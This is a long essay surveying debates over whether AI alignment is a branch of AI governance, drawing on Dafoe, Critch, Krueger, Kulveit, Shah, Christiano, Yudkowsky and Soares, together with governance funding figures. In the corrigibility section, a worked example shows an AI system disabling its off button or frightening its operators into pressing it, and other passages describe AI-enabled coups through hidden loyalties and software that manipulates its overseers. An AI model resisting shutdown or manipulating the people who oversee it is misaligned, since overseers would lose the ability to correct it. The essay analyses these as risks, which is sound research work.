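One of their thought experiments shows why this matters even when alignment is perfect. Imagine that ten years from now half of humanity can think a thousand times faster than today. Science and diplomacy might advance much faster. But if polluting industries sped up most, people could wreck the environment very quickly, and the upheaval might tempt some groups to seize power by force. The example involves no misaligned AI, because the people themselves think faster.

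Critch and Krueger leave open whether people who had well-behaved AI would manage to coordinate. On the optimistic view, they would do so by ordinary means. Governments banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the harm, and engineers have run the internet's basic protocols by rough consensus, in a body with no formal hierarchy. On the pessimistic view, technology outruns coordination, as it did when armies entered the First World War with machine guns and outdated tactics. Critch and Krueger conclude only that it would be wise to work out technical solutions before the world needs them.

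Much of the work they propose is computer science. One idea is an AI system that runs only while several parties consent, so that rival institutions could each hold some control over the other's technology. Another is a service that would help a committee overseeing an AI system settle its disagreements about facts. They also want criteria for how much computing power a group can have before outsiders should inspect its work. All of these carry risks. Someone who gained the power to shut down a shared system could threaten a society that depended on it, and software that tracks a committee's disagreements could learn to manipulate the committee.

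These proposals complicate the nesting claim. They address problems that remain after intent alignment, but political scientists couldn't carry them out alone, so work outside alignment isn't necessarily work for governance scholars. Shah, by contrast, would leave most of the many-to-many case to governments and courts. Each view could be right about different parts of that case.

### Would aligned AI solve the rest?

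Someone who puts alignment first can accept that all of these problems are real and still have a good reply. AI systems that were much more capable than people, and really trying to help, would be better advisers than anyone has ever had. They could draft treaties, design a constitution for a superintelligence, and warn their users about manipulation, and their work on these questions would be far better than most of what people write today. If alignment fails, solutions to the other problems will probably be useless, as Bostrom said of cooperation among developers. So it would make sense to solve alignment and leave the rest to the resulting systems.

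Several people in these debates accepted part of this. Shah told Dai that researchers who hoped to improve safety step by step, as AI became more capable, could leave human moral errors for later. Christiano expected AI systems to eventually do far more work than people on how to reason well about values. He added that much damage could happen before then, particularly if people built systems that were better at manipulating users than at helping them work out what they wanted.

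One difficulty is that an aligned adviser serves its operator. A dictator's AI would suggest ways to stay in power, and a company's AI would look for loopholes in the Windfall Clause. Good advice may still lead enemies to a bargain that suits them both, since wars and races harm everyone. But Dai pointed out that even if AI systems became excellent at cooperating, the terms of any deal would reflect who was strongest beforehand. People with no system of their own might have no part in the negotiations. The reply therefore depends on widespread access, and who gets access is one of the problems that alignment would leave unsolved.

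The other difficulty is that some matters may be settled before the good advice arrives. AI could upset nuclear deterrence early, because the risk comes, according to Dafoe's 2020 essay, from fairly mundane improvements in sensors and weapons. The windfall pledge is an even clearer case. A firm might promise hundreds of billions of dollars a year while it has a 1 per cent chance of having to pay. Once the money is in sight, the same promise costs its shareholders a fortune, and brilliant advice about fairness wouldn't change that, so anyone who wants such a pledge has to obtain it early.

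The reply is much stronger when delay would do little harm and the benefits of advice would spread widely. For example, O'Keefe and colleagues left open how to distribute the money, and people could reasonably decide that later with better advisers. The reply is weakest on who controls the first very powerful systems, because that determines who receives the advice. Whether the length of the list should affect where the next researcher works is a separate question.

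### Losing influence without a takeover

By 2025 Krueger, Kulveit and several others had developed the worry about competition into a full account of how humanity might lose control without a takeover. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because they need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output, and workers have received about 60 per cent of output for over a century. Firms have to make things people like to win customers, and governments have to keep people working to collect taxes.

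If AI does the work more cheaply, most people lose their wages and, with them, their power as consumers. Strikes and boycotts lose their force. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is true of some governments funded by oil revenue now. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay comfortable but no longer influence the direction of the economy. In the other, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs. In principle, this could happen even if every AI system carried out its assigned task correctly. Kulveit and colleagues call methods for aligning individual systems "not sufficient".

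Kulveit and colleagues expect remedies in one area to cause problems in another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income, people come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The same concern applies to the Windfall Clause, since people who receive a company's donations gain no power over it. Other proposals include tracking the share of output that AI produces, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI as stopgaps, because countries that accept them may fall behind those that don't. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

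They define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what people want, and they apply this to governments and markets as well as machines. This reverses the nesting claim, because keeping a state responsive to its citizens is then an alignment problem and governance becomes part of alignment. They call for research on "ecosystem alignment" that draws on economics, political science and systems ecology.

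Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not notice this process and stop it, because companies would use their growing wealth to influence both policy and public opinion. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds this kind of account too mechanical. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, and show a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Depositors who believe a bank is failing, for example, may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The approach of powerful AI could therefore set off mass movements and conflicts before the technology does most of what people fear. He calls such a break a "social singularity".

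The charge is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss checks between institutions, protest and regulation, and explain why they expect each to weaken. But they give reasons why opposition might fail rather than evidence that it would, and their claim that human influence could vanish permanently depends on opposition failing almost everywhere. Jedlička's argument isn't very reassuring, however, because opposition could either redirect the process or turn into a serious conflict of its own. If he is right, politics matters even more to the outcome than Kulveit and colleagues suppose.

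An alignment researcher could also object that if people had AI systems that understood their interests, the systems would presumably warn them that they were losing influence. The AI delegates that Kulveit and colleagues propose rely on something like this. But a warning helps only if the user can act on it. The owner of the delivery firm may know where the trend leads and still be unable to keep the human reviewers.

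### Coups and the grand challenges

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a state. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, and AI systems could replace them. The plotters might be officials whose AI workforce is loyal to them alone, or developers who have secretly built loyalty to themselves into systems that others use. They might also have exclusive access to the best systems for planning and hacking. All of these methods work better if the plotters can align AI with their own wishes. The remedies include rules about whom the systems obey, shared access to powerful capabilities, and technical audits for hidden loyalties, so they require both engineers and institutions.

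The argument depends on a few people having far better AI than everyone else, including the soldiers, judges and rival firms who might resist. If several groups have roughly equal AI, a coup is harder, but competition between them brings back the problem of value erosion.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also at Forethought, drew up the longest list in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which starts from the possibility that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. They discuss "grand challenges" that would follow, including new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracy, a scramble for resources in space, and the treatment of digital beings that might deserve moral consideration. They accept that aligned AI could handle some of these challenges, but argue that others will arrive before AI is capable enough to help, or will depend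 on decisions made before then.

Much of this depends on how quickly new technologies arrive. If a century's worth of inventions arrived over fifty years, legislatures and courts would have time to deal with many of the challenges one by one, as they have with earlier technologies. If they arrived over five, people would need AI's advice sooner and would have less time to judge whether to trust it.

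## 2020: what the wider framing implied for research and funding

In *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (September 2020), Dafoe tried to draw funding priorities from his broad view of governance. The essay, which also discussed constitution design and value erosion, was mainly for longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future. Many of them had come to the subject because they feared a superintelligent machine, and he wanted them to prepare for more conventional futures too.

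### Three perspectives on advanced AI

The main concern in what Dafoe calls the superintelligence perspective is an AI agent far more capable than any human. This perspective makes alignment look most urgent, and he thinks it is most useful for scenarios in which AI advances very suddenly, for instance by improving itself. He accepts that such an agent would be sufficient for an existential risk, but not that one is necessary.

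The ecology perspective replaces the single agent with a worldwide mixture of AI systems. Some might act like agents and others like services or companies, and together, or working with people, they could do strategically important tasks better than humans could without them. Hanson's economy of digital minds is one example, with no single moment at which a superintelligence takes over. In another, the engineer Eric Drexler expects many superhuman but narrow services, which he thinks would be easier to build safely than one general agent.

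The third perspective treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity. Dafoe abbreviates this to "GPT", which is unrelated to the language models of that name. Even quite ordinary AI could lower the share of income that goes to workers, make surveillance cheaper or shift military power. He considers this perspective the closest of the three to the views of most economists and policy analysts.

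Suppose a cyberattack shuts down a country's power grid. From the superintelligence perspective, one system might have caused it while pursuing its own goal. From the ecology perspective, thousands of trading, maintenance and security programs might have reacted to one another in a way nobody planned. From the general-purpose-technology perspective, AI might have made attack so much easier than defence that every government now expects to be attacked. Better alignment would help most in the first case and least in the last.

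Dafoe treats the wider framing as relevant even to someone who worries only about superintelligence, because they still need to know what kind of economy and rivalries it would emerge into.

### From perspectives to priorities

He would divide effort according to the weight each perspective deserves. The more risk comes from a superintelligent agent, especially one that might soon emerge from rapid self-improvement, the more sense it makes to concentrate on AI safety and on the few groups most likely to build such an agent, which would need a good culture, sound organisation and expertise in safety. To the extent that the risk comes from the dangers the other two perspectives describe, researchers need to work more broadly, because those dangers are spread over more scenarios and existing institutions have more influence on the outcome. The total risk might be just as high in that case.

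Dafoe gives no weights, so the rule can't determine a budget. Because he is uncertain, he recommends a "broad and diverse portfolio". He compares the field he wants to a metropolis, with dense links to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an isolated island. He admits that this makes choosing harder, since someone who gives every subject a little weight has to compare them all instead of ruling most of them out.

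The rule doesn't depend on the claim that safety is part of governance. A reader who sees the two as separate, complementary fields could still accept everything Dafoe says about the portfolio.

He does say that the two kinds of work affect each other's value. Sometimes they are substitutes, because progress in either managing competition between developers or safety research lowers the burden on the other. Sometimes they are complements. A better understanding of competition can show safety researchers what to work on, and a technical method for verifying what a lab is doing can make an agreement between countries possible. A donor can reasonably put everything into the cheaper of two substitutes, but neglecting one of two complements wastes part of the money spent on the other.

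How much governance can substitute for safety research depends on how competition affects safety. One reader of the essay objected that companies often compete on safety, as makers of cars and baby products do, and that competition becomes dangerous only when the harm falls on outsiders. Dafoe, who had written the essay at the Future of Humanity Institute, replied that by "safety" he meant safety beyond the precautions that help a developer win. He described competitive pressure as the slope of a curve that relates a developer's investment in winning to its chance of winning. If the contest is close to a lottery, or one lab is far ahead, extra effort barely changes the odds, so a developer loses little by being cautious. If two labs are level, a little more speed may change the odds a great deal. A developer might then accept more danger even if it alone would suffer, though Dafoe agreed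 that harm to others makes the problem much worse. On this account, a policy could reduce the burden on safety research by flattening the curve, without persuading anyone to care more about safety.

### Smoking and chemotherapy

Dafoe's main argument for the broader effort rests on risk factors, the philosopher Toby Ord's term for things that raise existential risk indirectly, such as international tension. He argues that a risk factor can deserve as much attention as a more direct cause, just as policies that reduce smoking can do more against cancer than investment in chemotherapy.

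The analogy is partly fair, but doctors know that reducing smoking reduces cancer. In AI policy, people are often unsure whether a measure would help or harm. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which appeared within months of the essay, describes this as the main difficulty in choosing what to fund. Open Philanthropy was the largest donor in the field, funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It did not know whether tighter regulation in America and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk, or increase it by favouring countries with lower safety standards.

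Open Philanthropy illustrates the effect of this uncertainty with a hypothetical grant of $1 million. If the grant has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise no effect, it is worth 40 units on average. If it also has a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, its average value falls to 20 units, although it is just as likely to succeed. The organisation had met this problem more often in governance than in its technical alignment grants, though it arose in both. For a funder that reasons this way, a risk factor may be very important and still not be worth spending money on until somebody works out which way to change it.

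### What governance research is for

Dafoe also asks what a research grant buys. In his model, research creates assets that later help people such as company heads, generals and diplomats make good decisions. An asset may be a technical solution, an insight, or a competent adviser whom a minister trusts. He contrasts the "product model", in which research is valuable mostly for its written answers to specific questions, with the "field-building model", in which it is valuable mostly for how doing it changes the researchers and their field. The product model suits work such as developing a COVID-19 vaccine.

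He estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the written product, such as expertise from other disciplines, more competent researchers, authority for thoughtful people, a wider network, and the training and placing of junior staff. In a footnote he put the written product's share higher for AI safety, "but still less than 50%".

Dafoe values governance papers so little because plans go out of date. He regards international control of AI as one of the most important problems, yet predicts that any blueprint written many years ahead is almost certain to fail. His evidence is the history of nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee that the world would need to control them. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe, the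 technical details of making a bomb and the personalities involved. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, nearly wrecked the most serious American plan, and Bernard Baruch, who presented it, argued for it badly. Dafoe concludes that experts would have helped most if they had known a wide range of subjects, could adapt to the moment and had access to the negotiators.

He qualifies the estimate in two ways. First, written answers become more valuable as a problem grows more urgent and specific, and the extreme case is drafting a constitution for a new institution. Second, researchers may still do best by trying to write good papers. Governments similarly award science grants on the merits of the research, but justify the spending by the trained people and new companies it produces.

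The 80 per cent figure is a guess, and Dafoe gives no method for it. It would be hard to test, since nobody has a good measure of credibility or readiness, and a weak project can always claim to have trained people. It also suited a centre like his own, which took on junior researchers. Still, later experience in technical safety gives it some support, including one case where papers were a small part of what the first grant bought. The *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, singles out MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. MATS began with a $250,000 grant in 2019, as a side project for some people connected with a Stanford student initiative, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year of about 100 each, and says that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

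### Where people and money went

The field Dafoe was advising was tiny. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) reported a core team of nine researchers in 2020, with 21 affiliates and collaborators. Nobody publishes a complete account of how the field has changed since then, but several partial ones exist.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of events and grants up to June 2026, has yearly figures for governance. For 2024 onwards, the largest funder's own totals, from the letter and Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, are better. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest, covers eleven funders, but adding up its estimates counts some donations twice. The staff figures are rough counts of people at known AI safety organisations.

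| What the figure counts | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Grants for governance, all recorded donors | $0.4 million (2018) | $18.4 million (2023) |
| Technical safety grants, largest funder | $46 million (2024) | $157 million (2025) |
| Technical safety, security and field-building grants, largest funder | $168 million (2024) | $351 million (2025) |
| All AI safety grants, eleven funders | About $550 million (2025) | About $1.8 billion (expected, 2026) |
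| Staff in technical safety | About 300 (2022) | About 600 (2025) |
| Staff in other AI safety work | About 100 (2022) | About 500 (2025) |

Governance and other non-technical work grew faster than technical work up to 2025, at least in staff, rising from a quarter of the total to nearly half. The count is shaky because it leaves out many academics who don't call their work AI safety, includes campaigning and forecasting in the non-technical group, and lists the UK AI Security Institute in both groups. About 85 of the 500 non-technical staff worked at three public bodies that Britain, the United States and the European Union set up in 2023 and 2024. These bodies account for about a fifth of the increase in non-technical staff.

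The *Genealogy* reports governance grants of $1.5 million for 2020, $3.6 million for 2021, $10.3 million for 2022 and $18.4 million for 2023, the last compared with $24.6 million for technical safety. These figures make the growth look more dramatic than it was, because the series starts from almost nothing and seems to leave out the $55 million that Open Philanthropy promised in 2019 to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. Spread over five years, that grant averaged more per year than the total recorded for 2022. The dataset is also incomplete for technical safety. It puts Open Philanthropy's 2024 total at about $28 million, against $46 million in the funder's own letter, and grant figures leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

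From 2025 the largest donor, Coefficient Giving, shifted its funding towards technical work. If its technical safety grants all fall within its wider total, as the labels suggest, their share of that total rose from about 27 per cent in 2024 to about 45 per cent in 2025. Coefficient Giving expected the wider total to pass $1 billion in 2026. That year it approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Its governance grants have been much smaller. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, received $11.5 million over two years (Good Ventures, 2025).

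Some grants are hard to classify as either technical safety or governance. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025), chief executive of Open Philanthropy, reports that the organisation spent about $25 million in 2024 on better tests of what AI agents can do. Engineers build such tests, so the money counts as technical safety. But the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of these tests to judge whether AI could help with cyberattacks or creating pandemics, which is the kind of complement Dafoe had described.

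### How far the framing can be credited

The essay was popular with its intended readers. According to GovAI, it won an Effective Altruism Forum prize and received more votes than any other post there that month. Open Philanthropy cited it and said that its own priorities "overlap with, but aren't identical to" Dafoe's. It also said that much of its work aimed to build institutions, professional networks and other assets for the field besides individual people. That aim is close to the field-building model.

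But this agreement doesn't show that the essay influenced funding, and the dates mostly suggest that it didn't. Open Philanthropy listed 37 grants made at least partly for their effect on AI governance, and 20 of them came before 2020. At least five came before Dafoe drafted his research agenda in July 2017. The list includes grants for his work at Yale in 2017 and at Oxford in 2018, so Open Philanthropy was funding work on the framing before the framing could guide its grants. He may well have shaped its thinking in conversation during those years, though the public record doesn't show it.

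Other causes more plausibly explain the later growth. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* links the rise in governance money to ChatGPT, which came out at the end of November 2022. That explanation fits 2023 better than 2022, when governance grants nearly tripled, mostly before ChatGPT's release. The paper also finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain and other countries set up safety institutes. Much of that money paid for technical work on testing AI models and making systems more robust. Donors were not simply following politicians, however. Berger saw less appetite for AI safety policy in 2024 than in 2023, but his organisation's governance team launched its first open call for proposals in 2024, covering six subjects.

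The recent turn towards technical work roughly fits Dafoe's rule for someone who has come to expect very powerful AI soon. Coefficient Giving cites that expectation and the prospect of new donors as reasons for spending faster. But it said technical grants rose in 2025 because more capable models had made safety experiments easier to do, so the field now lacked money and people more than promising lines of research. None of this reasoning depends on Dafoe's three perspectives. Coefficient Giving does describe its approach as diversified and says it has no single theory of how to make AI go well, but uncertainty alone could explain that.

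The broad view's clearest trace is in the naming of funding programmes. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* announced that its AI programme would be called "Navigating Transformative AI" and described the programme's purpose as helping humanity to navigate the transition successfully. This is almost Dafoe's definition of AI governance, but the update used "governance and policy" for only one of the programme's three kinds of work, beside technical safety and capacity building. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) likewise lists technical safety and governance side by side as the new fund's main priorities.

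Coefficient Giving has since divided its governance work further. Its *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced that American AI policy would move to a new director, who also oversees a fund for economic growth and housing, while international policy would stay with the older governance team. This arrangement is compatible with Dafoe's metropolis model, since it connects AI policy with people who work on other subjects. But a donor that thought of alignment as a branch of governance would probably not have placed AI policy closer to housing than to alignment research.

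## 2018–2022: why some alignment researchers rejected the nesting

Several alignment researchers thought it was a mistake to see alignment as a branch of governance, and the largest donors never organised their grants that way. The researchers objected to treating their subject as one governance topic among many, though few of them opposed policy work. They argued this in comment threads, talks and newsletters, often while debating what people should work on next.

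### Two words that each cover everything

On Yudkowsky's broad definition, alignment already includes whatever must go right for advanced AI to have good results, so it can't be part of something larger. In a LessWrong exchange, one participant resisted this by defining safety and governance narrowly. Safety is the problem of building AI systems that do what their designers intend, and governance is the problem of how society can use the resulting power well and avoid destroying itself with it. On this usage, making sure that nobody builds unsafe AI is only a minor part of governance, so the two fields overlap slightly and neither contains the other.

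Another participant in that exchange replied with narrower definitions of both words. Safety is the problem of building AI systems that do what their designers intend, and governance is the problem of how society can use the resulting power well and avoid destroying itself with it. Making sure that nobody builds unsafe AI is part of governance, but not the largest part. Under these definitions, the two fields overlap slightly and neither contains the other, much as in Dafoe's footnote.

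The objection based on the broad definition of alignment is sound but proves little, because Dafoe's looser definition of governance is just as broad. Either field can contain the other, depending on which term is defined more narrowly.

A stronger version of the objection is that misalignment makes up most of the danger, whatever people call it. Dafoe's 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute cites Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk over the next hundred years. Ord put the risk at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, and 1 in 6 from everything together. Unaligned AI would then account for roughly three-fifths of the total. These are one philosopher's judgements, though, and they don't include a separate figure for tyranny or war that AI makes more likely, so they can't show how misalignment compares with the other dangers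 on Dafoe's list. Misalignment would still be part of the problem even if it made up nine-tenths of it, but it would then look wrong for a research programme to give it a quarter of the attention because it was one of four items.

### A category with too much in it

Some readers thought that a field broad enough to include alignment was too broad to be useful. In an exchange under Dafoe's essay, the pseudonymous user Pongo asked why the same category should hold people steering a Manhattan Project for superintelligence and people designing policies to protect equality as ordinary AI spreads. Pongo found it more confusing to think about the two together than separately, and later wrote that Dafoe's definition seemed "synonymous with the AI risk problem in its entirety" (*All of Pongo's Comments + Replies*).

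Markus Anderljung, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued for keeping the broad category for the time being. He thought the two groups needed some of the same expertise, since both could learn from how earlier powerful technologies, such as nuclear weapons, came into use. The field was also young, and nobody yet knew which of its problems were most pressing, so specialisation could come later.

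Pongo accepted the argument for not specialising early but doubted that different governance problems overlap much. Pongo thought the history of the bomb might help someone plan for a secret superintelligence project, but would help little with inequality caused by thousands of companies using AI. Pongo guessed that governance might mean "all the non-technical stuff that we need to sort out regarding AI risk". Anderljung called this a great first guess and basically his favourite definition, but he found negative definitions unsatisfying and offered a positive one with descriptive and normative parts, like Dafoe's. Pongo remained unconvinced that any positive definition would cover the same work.

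Pongo does not appear in the thread as an alignment researcher, but the exchange matters because Anderljung, a member of the centre most associated with the nesting claim, conceded that he preferred to define governance as the non-technical work on AI risk. That definition excludes technical alignment, so it makes the nesting claim false, at least as a claim about kinds of work. He seems to have regarded the broad category as a temporary convenience.

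The negative definition would also leave software for verifying treaties outside governance. Dafoe instead argued in his handbook chapter that the field should have an "expansive ambitious scope, commensurate to the challenges". That is a good reason for governance scholars to read widely and work with engineers, but it doesn't set a limit on their field, and without one people will go on adding to it. A later comment on the essay proposed a further category, "probing risk", for harm that arises because developers deploy AI without deciding what it is for.

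### The eighth item out of nine

A long list can also make its entries look equally important. A slide of near-term problems from Dafoe's Puerto Rico talk, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), lists alignment eighth of nine items, between security and innovation. Dafoe was not ranking dangers, but an official who skimmed the slide would not learn that some researchers thought an alignment failure could kill everyone.

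Critch and Krueger, who were friendly to governance research, adopted the term "existential safety" in 2020 because applying AI research to human survival differs from applying it to smaller-scale harms. Critch explained the choice in an interview with the Future of Life Institute. According to one listener's notes, he said that using "AI safety" without qualification produces a bait-and-switch for both sides. Someone who came to work on safer warehouse robots finds the conversation turning to extinction, while someone worried about extinction finds researchers working on warehouse robots.

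His complaint is about the researchers' own label, so dissolving the governance field would not fix it. The term "alignment" has broadened too, and Yudkowsky began using the half-joking name "AI notkilleveryoneism" for the work he cared about. One of Critch's later readers pointed out that people who work on any kind of safety will naturally call their field AI safety, and nobody can stop them.

Dafoe would presumably reply that a broad field attracts people whom a narrow one would put off, such as antitrust lawyers and specialists in nuclear deterrence, and that some of them will end up working on the extreme risks. He had also explicitly named human extinction in his 2018 list of four catastrophes. It is hard to tell from staff and funding records whether the broad label distracted people on balance, because technical and governance work both grew quickly. The label is more likely to distract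 readers who see only a slide or a list of topics than those who read the agenda.

### A machine that resists correction

The objection most closely associated with Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is that alignment has to come first. Laws, audits and courts work on people and companies because people and companies can be corrected, for example by fines or by police closing a building. These institutions would not work on a superintelligent system that does not accept correction. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), a list of more than forty reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky argued that researchers must succeed on the first critical try, because a failure with a sufficiently powerful system leaves nobody to try again. He said he would accept even a system that could do some decisive engineering task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than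 a billion people.

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI for several years, had worked on the technical side of this with Yudkowsky and two others in *Corrigibility* (2015). A system is corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to change it or switch it off. An example with invented numbers shows why this is hard to arrange. Suppose a system assigns a value of 100 to finishing its task and 0 to being switched off, and expects a 30 per cent chance that its operators will press the off button. Its expected value is 70 if it leaves the button alone. If it loses 5 points of value by disabling the button, its expected value is 95, so it disables the button.

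One fix is to make the system value being switched off as well, but this creates new problems. If it values that at 110, it does best by getting its operators to press the button, perhaps by frightening them. If it values both outcomes at exactly 100, it has no reason to interfere with the button, but also no reason to maintain it. If the wiring fails and a repair would reduce the value it achieves by 1, the system leaves the button broken. It also has no reason to put such buttons in any machines it builds. Soares and his colleagues examined several proposals of this kind and found none that met all their requirements.

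Other researchers hoped to avoid the problem by giving the system no fixed goal. Shah's 2020 talk *What's been happening in AI alignment?* describes "assistance games", in which the machine tries to satisfy a person's wishes but is uncertain what they are. Suppose it estimates that a plan has a 60 per cent chance of benefiting the person by 100 and a 40 per cent chance of harming them by 200. Going ahead is worth −20 on average. Letting the person decide is worth 60, because they will stop the plan if it is harmful. If the person tries to switch the machine off, that is evidence that it was doing a poor job, so the machine complies.

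Shah added that these games take an extreme amount of computation and need a good model of how people's behaviour relates to their preferences, which social scientists have found very hard to produce. Yudkowsky objected that the machine's uncertainty would run out. Once it had learned everything it could from people, it would gain nothing by deferring to them, and if it had learned the wrong thing, it would keep acting on it.

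Soares was still making the case in 2025. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, he discussed whether anyone can predict the behaviour of systems that developers "grow" rather than "craft", and what this means for accountability. Engineers choose the training process but don't write the system's aims line by line. A bridge-builder should be able to tell an inspector why a beam is there, but the developers of a large AI model often can't explain why it behaves as it does.

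All of this supports the claim that no institution could govern an uncorrectable superintelligence once it was switched on. It doesn't show that alignment lies outside governance, since alignment could be both necessary to governance and part of it. It also doesn't show that institutions are useless beforehand, when they have to correct companies and governments rather than a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky answered that last point in 2022, writing that humanity could not simply decide not to build such systems, because the necessary chips were everywhere and the algorithms kept improving. If the leading developer held back, he expected several others to have the same dangerous ability within about two years. His alternative was a "pivotal act", in which the first group with a sufficiently aligned system would use it to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous one.

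This plan puts alignment first, but its central step is political, because one group would impose a ban on the rest of the world. That same year, Critch objected that a company known to be planning such an act would alarm its rivals and governments and make cooperation harder long before it had the machine. Yudkowsky's reason for setting institutions aside in 2022 was therefore a political forecast, that states would not act together in time. Dafoe might have disputed the forecast, but his field exists to study such questions.

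Christiano's view of how things might go wrong gives institutions a larger role. In his 2021 *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, someone asked him to suppose that AI had driven humanity extinct and to explain why. His best guess was that developers had not even used the best methods available, and that things had gradually gone wrong while people loudly objected. Watchdogs would have had fairly good arguments, and the unfixed problems would be "fairly obvious but not quite obvious enough that institutions can respond intelligently". He also saw a reasonable chance that humanity would fail by doing a poor job when it mattered, even if alignment was not extremely hard. In both cases, better institutions might have saved humanity without any new theory, whereas if alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky thinks, they could at most have delayed extinction.

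### The technical problem most worth extra effort

Shah's objection is milder than Yudkowsky's and doesn't depend on expecting catastrophe by default. In a comment on the diagram Christiano posted on LessWrong, Shah described building powerful systems that try to do what people want as "the major technical problem which differentially increases long-term safety", meaning that the work adds more to safety than to the general power of AI. Research that makes AI more reliable often fails this test, since more reliable products are also more capable and sell better. Shah still wanted techniques such as transparency and formal verification, but to check that a system's motives were sound rather than to improve its performance.

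Shah acknowledged other risks in his 2020 talk. He began his list with humanity's unreadiness for the effects of AI, and mentioned conflict between the United States and China, technological change too fast for people to adjust to, and the permanent adoption of bad values. He said these could lead to catastrophe without any AI system intending it, noted that some researchers were working on ways to combine the preferences of everyone affected, and moved on. In September 2020 he covered Dafoe's essay in issue 118 of his newsletter and compared the risks it described with those of intent alignment.

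Shah's position is compatible with much of the broad view, since someone can accept all four of Dafoe's catastrophes and still think that people with technical skills should work on intent alignment. But Shah was comparing it with other technical problems, such as competence and robustness, so a donor can't learn from his comment whether a lawyer drafting safety rules would do more good than another alignment researcher. His comment does count against letting the outline of the governance problem set the technical agenda. A governance scholar might reasonably ask engineers for better detection of fake videos, but Shah would probably want most of them to keep working on intent alignment.

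Christiano gave another argument for separation in the same question-and-answer session. He said he wanted to keep alignment techniques apart from decisions about values and about whose preferences count, and was surprised that this was controversial. Researchers could then make progress without first settling who should be in charge, and a method that works for one operator may work for a committee or a parliament. The best reply is Iason Gabriel's doubts about solving the technical part first, because a training method can favour some values over others. The two positions are close in practice. A team can test whether a model deceives its operator without taking a view on who the operator should be, but the choice of whose ratings to train on is political from the start.

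In *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?*, a 2021 forum discussion, Steven Byrnes said he thought alignment research was a top priority whether AI improves gradually in the hands of many groups or a single system suddenly races ahead. He disclosed that he did such research himself. Advocates of the broad view might expect alignment to matter less in the gradual case, since no single machine then decides everything. But developers were pursuing about a dozen quite different approaches to human-level AI, and Byrnes thought it likely that more than one would work. If so, it matters a great deal which of them people can align, and a regulator who wanted to favour the safer approach would first need researchers to identify it. Byrnes also said that alignment was certainly not the only thing to do, and that a world of many AI systems needed work of its own.

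### Critch's dissent from the other side

Critch disagreed with the usual case for alignment research for nearly the opposite reason. He thought researchers were too ready to assume that technical safety work does good by itself. In a 2020 post assessing how much existing areas of AI research might reduce existential risk, he wrote that present-day technical research could help mainly by "anticipating, legitimizing and fulfilling governance demands" that would arise over the next 10 to 30 years.

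Critch pointed out that governing bodies often can't demand a solution until somebody has made some progress towards it. For example, legislators might one day want to require companies to show why an AI system reached a decision. If researchers anticipate this and start on methods of explanation now, even a partial method would legitimise the demand, because companies could no longer say it was impossible to meet, and a complete method would let them meet it. By this standard, Critch thought little of some work that many safety researchers valued. He expected progress on making systems cope with unfamiliar conditions, for instance, mostly to help companies deploy AI faster, though he saw educational value in the subject and did not want people to stop studying it.

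Critch came closer than the other researchers to accepting the nesting claim in practice, because he thought the value of technical work depends on what institutions do with it. But he asked technical researchers to predict demands that did not exist yet, rather than have governance scholars assign the work, so that the research would come years before the politics.

Critch's priorities followed partly from his optimism about ordinary alignment. John Maxwell, who took notes on the interview with the Future of Life Institute and warned that they might be inaccurate, understood Critch to expect that strong economic incentives would get the alignment problem solved. Critch thought existential risk was most likely to come from competition among many AI systems and their owners, which has side effects that no company has a commercial reason to prevent. He and Krueger had argued that safety methods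 built for a single overseer would not be enough, though research might sensibly begin there. One commenter on his post agreed that many serious problems would remain after alignment, but suggested that there were default ways to extend methods for one person and one system to larger groups, and asked which risks of doing so technical research could reduce.

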